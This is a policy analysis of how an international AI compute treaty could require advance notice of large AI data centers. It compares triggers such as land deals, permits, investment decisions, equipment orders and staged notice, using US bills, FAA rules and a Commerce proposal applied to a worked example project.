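Suppose a developer finishes a hall the size of the first one at Abilene, with power and cooling, and tells inspectors that it has no tenant and no opening date. Under a 180-day rule, the developer doesn't have to notify them. The chips arrive on 1 April and training begins on 20 April. Once all the chips are running, the hall could cross the draft treaty's limit within about a day. Inspectors can then prove that the developer should have notified them the previous autumn, but the prohibited run may already be over.

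The treaty could prevent some of these cases by banning delivery of AI chips to a hall until 180 days after its notification. Earlier delivery would then be a breach, and inspectors could act before the first workload if a supplier, carrier or informant told them about it. To catch chips that the owner already had in a warehouse, inspectors would also need the right to visit finished halls that were supposed to be empty, and to return every few weeks, since a violator may need only 19 days.

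## Rules that combine several milestones

A rule tied to one milestone misses projects that skip it, such as warehouse conversions that involve no land purchase. A treaty can catch more of these projects by referring to several milestones. It could start the duty to notify when the first event on a list occurs, require forecasts on fixed dates, or require a series of notifications as each project advances.

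A hypothetical project makes these designs easier to compare. A developer signs an option contract for land on 1 January 2027 and submits a final site plan on 1 October 2027. It places a non-cancellable order for transformers on 1 January 2028. Its board takes the final investment decision (FID) on 1 July 2028, and crews break ground on 1 October 2028. The first AI chips arrive on 1 December 2029, and the data center starts operating on 1 January 2030.

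### The earliest event on a list

On 23 April 2026 Representative LaMonica McIver of New Jersey introduced H.R. 8488, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Developers, owners and operators would have to announce an AI data center at least 180 days before taking a "definitive step" to establish it. The bill lists five such steps:

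1. signing a binding purchase agreement, long-term lease or option contract for land "specifically zoned or designated" for an AI data center;
2. signing a binding agreement with an electric utility for the high-voltage power the facility needs;
3. starting substantial physical work on the site, such as grading, excavation or installing industrial cooling;
4. submitting a final site plan application, or receiving a critical environmental permit required specifically for large-scale computing;
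5. placing non-cancelable orders for long-lead equipment, such as generators or chillers.

Other actions can count if they are overt and verifiable and show a significant financial or legal commitment. A final investment decision (FID) probably doesn't count by itself, because a private board vote is not overt.

A developer cannot avoid giving notice by changing the order of the steps on this list. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives also covers retrofitted and leased buildings, so xAI would have needed to give notice 180 days before it contracted for power or installed cooling at Colossus 1. Companies that share a project must issue one joint announcement, and each is responsible for all of it. This rule would suit a campus like Abilene, which involves three companies.

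A list also gives outsiders more chances to prove a breach. Suppose they have a 30% chance of proving a land deal, a 50% chance of proving a permit application and a 40% chance of proving an equipment order. If these chances are independent, outsiders have a 79% chance of proving at least one (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). But the chances are not independent if one government controls the land register, the permit office and the factory, so the list helps least against a state hiding its own project.

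The 180-day notice period creates a different problem. If the land in the example is zoned for AI data centers, signing the option is the first definitive step, and notice is due 180 days earlier, on 5 July 2026. On that day the developer has not signed, filed or ordered anything, and nobody outside the company could know that notice was due. Strictly speaking, there is no breach until the company signs on 1 January 2027, because it could still put off the option. If the option stays out of the public register, outsiders may not discover it until the site plan application in October 2027, 15 months after the notice was due.

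As with an FID trigger, a developer who starts grading without giving notice is in breach from the first day, but the inspectorate gets no extra warning if the developer stays silent.

The first item on McIver's list is also uncertain. Zoning codes rarely single out AI data centers, and the bill doesn't define "designated", which could refer to a planning office's decision or to the developer's own drawings. If the option doesn't count, notice is due on 4 April 2027, 180 days before the site plan application, which moves the due date by nine months.

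Honest developers would have to publish a location six months before they could secure it. The bill aims to inform communities "before deals are finalized", according to *McIver Introduces Bill to Stop Surprise AI Data Center Development* (Office of Rep. LaMonica McIver, 2026). This would benefit residents, but also landowners who want a higher price and rivals who want the same power connection. A treaty could keep the notice confidential, though the developer would still have to wait 180 days before signing.

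### The aviation rule

An older American rule uses fewer milestones and a shorter notice period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safe, Efficient Use, and Preservation of the Navigable Airspace*, builders of certain structures must notify the FAA, the aviation regulator, at least 45 days before they start construction or apply for a construction permit, whichever comes first. The FAA's *Notification of Proposed Construction or Alteration on Airport Part 77* explains that the rule covers anything more than 200 feet tall and many lower structures near airports. If the example data center were covered, notice would be due by 17 August 2027.

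The FAA (2010) had found its previous 30-day notice period too short, especially when it needed public comments, and proposed 60 days. Aviation companies largely supported the longer period and builders opposed it. Electronic filing then made reviews faster, and the agency chose 45 days after concluding that even cases with public comments needed no more. An AI inspectorate could also set its notice period by measuring how long its own reviews take. It could require longer notice for difficult types of project, as the FAA later proposed with a 90-day period for permanent wind energy systems.

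The rule is also unclear about how to count the 45 days. It refers only to days, but the agency's regional guidance says to count working days. Notice in the example would then be due at the end of July instead of 17 August. A treaty should specify calendar days.

Builders also complained about having to wait for FAA review before urgent repairs. A factory might need a tall crane to replace its rooftop air conditioning, and they thought it unreasonable to close the factory while the agency studied the crane. The FAA declined to write a special procedure and told builders to ask its specialists for a quick review. A data center treaty could avoid most such cases by not requiring a new notification for like-for-like repairs, such as replacing a failed transformer.

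### Does the first item bring in too many false alarms?

A rule triggered by the earliest of several events produces at least as many notifications as the most common of those events would alone. In the earlier invented example, 100 projects acquired land and 36 eventually operated. Suppose that under McIver's bill, developers announce another 20 projects but abandon them during the 180-day wait. The inspectorate then receives 120 notifications, 84 of them false alarms. That is about 2.3 false alarms for each operating facility, compared with 0.67 under a permit trigger.

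Drafters can avoid most of this by leaving land deals off the list. A list that starts with permit filing and adds equipment orders and physical work produces about 60 notifications, plus a few from projects that skip the permit. Leaving land deals off shortens the lead time by nine months. A government that builds on its own land may never file for a permit, but its equipment orders and physical work would still trigger notification.

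Dropping land deals from the rule doesn't help if the inspectorate needs more warning than a permit filing gives. It would then have to accept the extra false alarms, or ask so little of early notifiers that a false alarm hardly matters.

### The Commerce Department's rolling forecast

Under a rolling forecast, companies report at fixed intervals what they plan to do in the coming months, so nobody has to identify the exact day a project became serious. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such a rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would require American companies and anyone located in the United States to email the bureau if they were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, or planned to within six months. The proposal also covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

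A cluster counted as large if it met two conditions: 

- data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second connected its machines, directly or through one another;
- its theoretical peak for AI training was above 10²⁰ operations per second.

10²⁰ operations per second is about 50,000 H100s at the chip speed used earlier to estimate training times, or about 100,000 with a more precise number format that halves that speed. The first building at Abilene would have been above the threshold in either case.

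Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. An April notification, for example, had to include activities planned until 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The company had 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing and seven days to answer requests for clarification.

The amount of warning such a rule gives depends on how far ahead companies must report their plans and how often they report. If they report their plans for the next *H* months every *R* months, a project planned well in advance first appears in a report between *H* − *R* and *H* months before it happens. The Commerce proposal would therefore have given between three and six months of warning. An inspectorate that needs 12 months of warning and receives quarterly reports would have to ask for plans up to 15 months ahead, when many of them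 are less certain.

Fast projects can leave much less time. If, the day after a reporting date, a company decides on a 122-day conversion like the one Musk claimed for Colossus 1, its next report is due about three months later, when only a month of work remains.

### What "developing" a cluster means

The proposal defined "company", "training" and many other terms, but not "developing". A company might count as developing a cluster when its architects design the building, when crews start construction, or only when technicians connect the machines.

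In the example, if construction counts as developing, the work planned for 1 October 2028 belongs in the report due on 15 April 2028. If nothing counts until the chips arrive in December 2029, the first report is due on 15 July 2029. A company could choose the later date in good faith and give the inspectorate 15 months less warning.

The word "developing" also affects who has to report. A firm that builds the hall and leases it to a cloud company never owns a cluster, so it has to report only if construction counts as developing. Otherwise, only the cloud company reports. A treaty should either replace "developing" with specific events, which again requires defining each milestone, or require reports from everyone with a planned role in the facility.

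A forecast is hard to disprove because companies change their plans. To show that a report was false, the inspectorate has to prove that the plan existed on the reporting date, for instance with a signed chip order or board minutes. An equipment or FID trigger requires the same evidence. But a company that hides a project for two years has to file about eight false reports, and one early document could disprove every report filed after it.

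That advantage depends on requiring companies to report even when they have no plans. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that had notified BIS of a cluster had to either report something new or confirm that it had nothing to add in each of the next seven quarters. A company that had never reported didn't have to confirm anything, so its silence could mean either that it had no plans or that it was hiding them. A treaty should require every state to report each quarter, even if only to confirm that it knows of no new projects.

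The proposal never got a real test, so what happened to it is weak evidence about whether quarterly forecasts would work. It relied on a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). A new order in the Federal Register (2025) directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old one that conflicted with the new policy. The policy database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not finalized. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) mentions a pilot survey earlier that year, but BIS treats survey answers as confidential.

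### Staged notice

Staged notice is a series of notifications about one project, each more detailed and binding than the last. The current nuclear timetable is the closest existing example. A version for AI data centers could have three stages.

| Stage | When it is due | What the developer reports | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | With the first permit application, equipment order for a named site or physical work, whichever is earliest | Site, planned power, responsible company, expected opening date, any agreement with a user | 1 October 2027 |
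| Declaration | Within 14 days of the FID, and always before physical work starts | Drawings, construction phases, power and cooling equipment, owner and operator | 15 July 2028 |
| Confirmation | At least 60 days before the first AI chips arrive | Finished layout, number and type of chips, delivery dates, user | 2 October 2029 |

The early notice is confidential, and the developer can change or cancel its plans as long as it tells the inspectorate. The declaration is binding, so the developer must build what it declared or first file an amendment. After the confirmation, inspectors visit the finished hall, and no chips may arrive until the 60 days have passed. The wait can be shorter than the 180 days suggested for a rule with only one notification, because inspectors will have been preparing since the declaration.

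The transformer order in the example comes six months before the FID. A treaty that treats major supply contracts as evidence of a decision would presume that the developer had committed itself by 1 January 2028. The declaration would then be due on 15 January, unless board minutes showed that the directors had not yet approved construction.

Staged notice lets the inspectorate spend little on uncertain projects. Suppose its 12 months of preparation start with six months of design review, which costs one unit per site, and end with six months of work on monitoring equipment, which costs ten. In the earlier example, 60 projects filed for permits and 40 reached FID.

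| Rule | Total cost (units) | Design review finished (months before operation) | Monitoring equipment ready (months before operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit filing only | 660 | 21 | 15 |
| FID only | 440 | 12 | 6 |
| Staged notice | 460 | 21 | 12 |

Staged notice costs about 5% more than the FID rule here, but the design review ends three months before the company commits its money instead of six months after. This result assumes that design review is much cheaper than the equipment, which seems likely.

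A fast builder could still file all three notifications within a few weeks, so the treaty should also require a minimum gap between the declaration and the first chip delivery. With a 180-day gap, a builder who declared a project on its first day and finished it in 122 days would have to wait at least eight weeks for its chips. The slower project in the example would not have to wait, because its chips arrive more than 16 months after the declaration.

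### Updates, renewals and withdrawals

A developer should have to update its notification when the site, owner or user changes, when planned power changes by more than, say, 10%, or when the opening date moves up by more than a month, because an earlier opening leaves less time for inspection. The developer can report delays in its next regular report.

Early notices should also expire, so that dead projects don't stay on the register. The FAA's clearances are a possible model. They expire after 18 months, or sooner if the builder abandons the project. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, builders must request an extension at least 15 days before the clearance expires, and projects that need no broadcasting permit can get only one extension, of up to 18 months.

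Suppose 60 developers file early notices each year, 20 of them cancel before FID, and 36 build facilities that start running 27 months after the notice. Leaving aside the four that fail after FID, the register holds 81 notices at any time for facilities that will be completed. If notices for cancelled projects expire 18 months after filing, the register also holds 30 of those, so 73% of its notices are for facilities that will be completed. If they stay for five years, it holds 100 of them, and the share falls to 45%.

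When a notice expires, the inspectorate should not assume that the project has ended. A developer that drops the project should have to file a withdrawal stating what remains on the site, including any building, substation or stored equipment. If the developer files neither a renewal nor a withdrawal, inspectors should contact it. A developer that later revives the project would file a new early notice before doing any more work.

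### When each rule would require notice

The next table applies the rules to the example project as if each one covered the facility. Some were written for other industries, and one, the EU energy rule, has been repealed.

| Rule | First notice due | Months before operation |
|---|---|---|
| McIver bill, if the option counts | 5 July 2026 | 42 |
| Land trigger that includes options | 1 January 2027 | 36 |
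| McIver bill, if the option doesn't count | 4 April 2027 | 33 |
| US aviation rule | 17 August 2027 | 28 |
| Permit trigger; AB 1577 (early estimates); Euratom Article 42; staged notice | 1 October 2027 | 27 |
| Equipment order trigger | 1 January 2028 | 24 |
| Commerce proposal, if construction counts as "developing" | 15 April 2028 | 21 |
| FID trigger; current nuclear rule | 1 July 2028 | 18 |
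| Groundbreaking trigger | 1 October 2028 | 15 |
| 1976 nuclear rule, with chips in place of nuclear material | 4 June 2029 | 7 |
| Warner bill (S.5054) | 5 July 2029 | 6 |
| Commerce proposal, if only chips count | 15 July 2029 | 6 |
| EU Regulation 256/2014 (report reaches the Commission) | 31 July 2029 | 5 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 17 November 2029 | 1 |

The McIver and Warner bills both require 180 days' notice, but their notices fall due three years apart because one counts back from the first commitment and the other from operation. The choice of event therefore matters far more than the number of days. An inspectorate that needs 12 months would be late under every rule listed below groundbreaking in the table.

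The EU date is late because of the two-year reporting cycle. The early dates are weak because the developer leaves no public record, except perhaps the option, until the site plan application on 1 October 2027. A company that wanted to stay silent could therefore probably do so for the first 15 months of the McIver rule.

### Paperwork and leaks

Staged notice requires more filings than a single trigger. In the 100-project example, the three stages produce 136 notifications, not counting updates, while a permit trigger produces 60. Companies would also have to track which stage each project had reached, and a missed deadline could delay a billion-dollar building.

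The reporting work itself is probably manageable. BIS estimated that its quarterly reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, including time spent on questions about AI models as well as clusters. Developers already prepare most of the information for permit offices, utilities and lenders, so the inspectorate could accept copies. It could also let developers confirm that nothing has changed instead of filling in the form again, as BIS proposed.

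Delay is a more serious problem than paperwork. If officials could raise new objections to the floor plan at every stage, a developer might never know whether it could go ahead with its design. The treaty should give the inspectorate a deadline for objecting to each declaration. After that, it could object again only if the developer changed the design or new evidence showed that the declaration was false.

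Early notices may also leak. US law keeps answers to BIS surveys confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defense, according to the Federal Register. An international inspectorate may employ people from rival states, so a company has less reason to trust it with information about an undisclosed site.

Starting at permit filing reduces this risk, because by then the local office knows the site and the developer usually controls the land. In the example, the developer has held its option for nine months, so a leak cannot raise the price of that parcel, but it could still raise the price of neighboring land or reveal the company's plans to a competitor.

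For sensitive sites, a developer could file the address in sealed form. The developer would give the inspectorate the country, planned power, expected opening date and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the full document that doesn't reveal its contents. When the developer later disclosed the document, the inspectorate could recalculate the hash to confirm that the address hadn't been changed. If analysts found an unexplained building site in the meantime, they could require developers in that country to open their sealed notices.

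Sealed filing keeps the site's address confidential but prevents an early design review. A dishonest developer could also file sealed notices for several sites and open only the convenient one. The inspectorate should therefore require developers to open every sealed notice eventually, including those for canceled projects. Sealed filing is probably best as an exception that ends at the declaration.

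### What should count as a violation

At the early stage, a developer should be in violation if it submits a permit application, places an order for a named site or starts physical work without notifying the inspectorate, or if it conceals a known fact, such as the site or an agreement with a user. Changing the design, losing a tenant or canceling the project should not be violations if the developer reports them. A wrong forecast should be a violation only if the developer knew better at the time, for example if it told the inspectorate to expect 80 megawatts in the same week that it asked a utility for 300.

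Penalties at this stage should distinguish mistakes from deception, as S.5054, a bill before the U.S. Senate, does. A developer that reports its own missed notice after two weeks might pay a small fine, while one that denies the project until inspectors produce the permit file should pay much more. McIver's bill would instead leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which would treat a missing announcement as an unfair or deceptive business practice. That approach may suit public announcements by companies, but a treaty also has to deal with governments.

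At the declaration stage, it should be a violation to start physical work without a declaration, regardless of what the board minutes record, or to build a larger or substantially different facility without an amendment. Satellite estimates of power can easily be wrong by a third, so inspectors should measure the equipment on site before alleging that a facility modestly exceeds its declared power. An additional hall is easier to prove. If a developer withdraws a project and then keeps building, the inspectorate should presume that the developer acted deliberately, because an honest one could have filed again.

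The most serious violations come at the confirmation stage: bringing in AI chips before the waiting period ends, running them, or refusing the inspection. A fine would be a poor remedy because a large hall could complete a prohibited training run within hours. The state should be required to cut power to the computing equipment and keep it off until inspectors finish.

A company may also hide a project from its government. The state should then have a short period, perhaps 14 days from when officials learn of the project, to stop the work and notify the inspectorate. If it doesn't, the state becomes responsible for the violation. Officials could claim they had only just found out, so inspectors would need access to permit files and correspondence with the utility to check when the government first knew.
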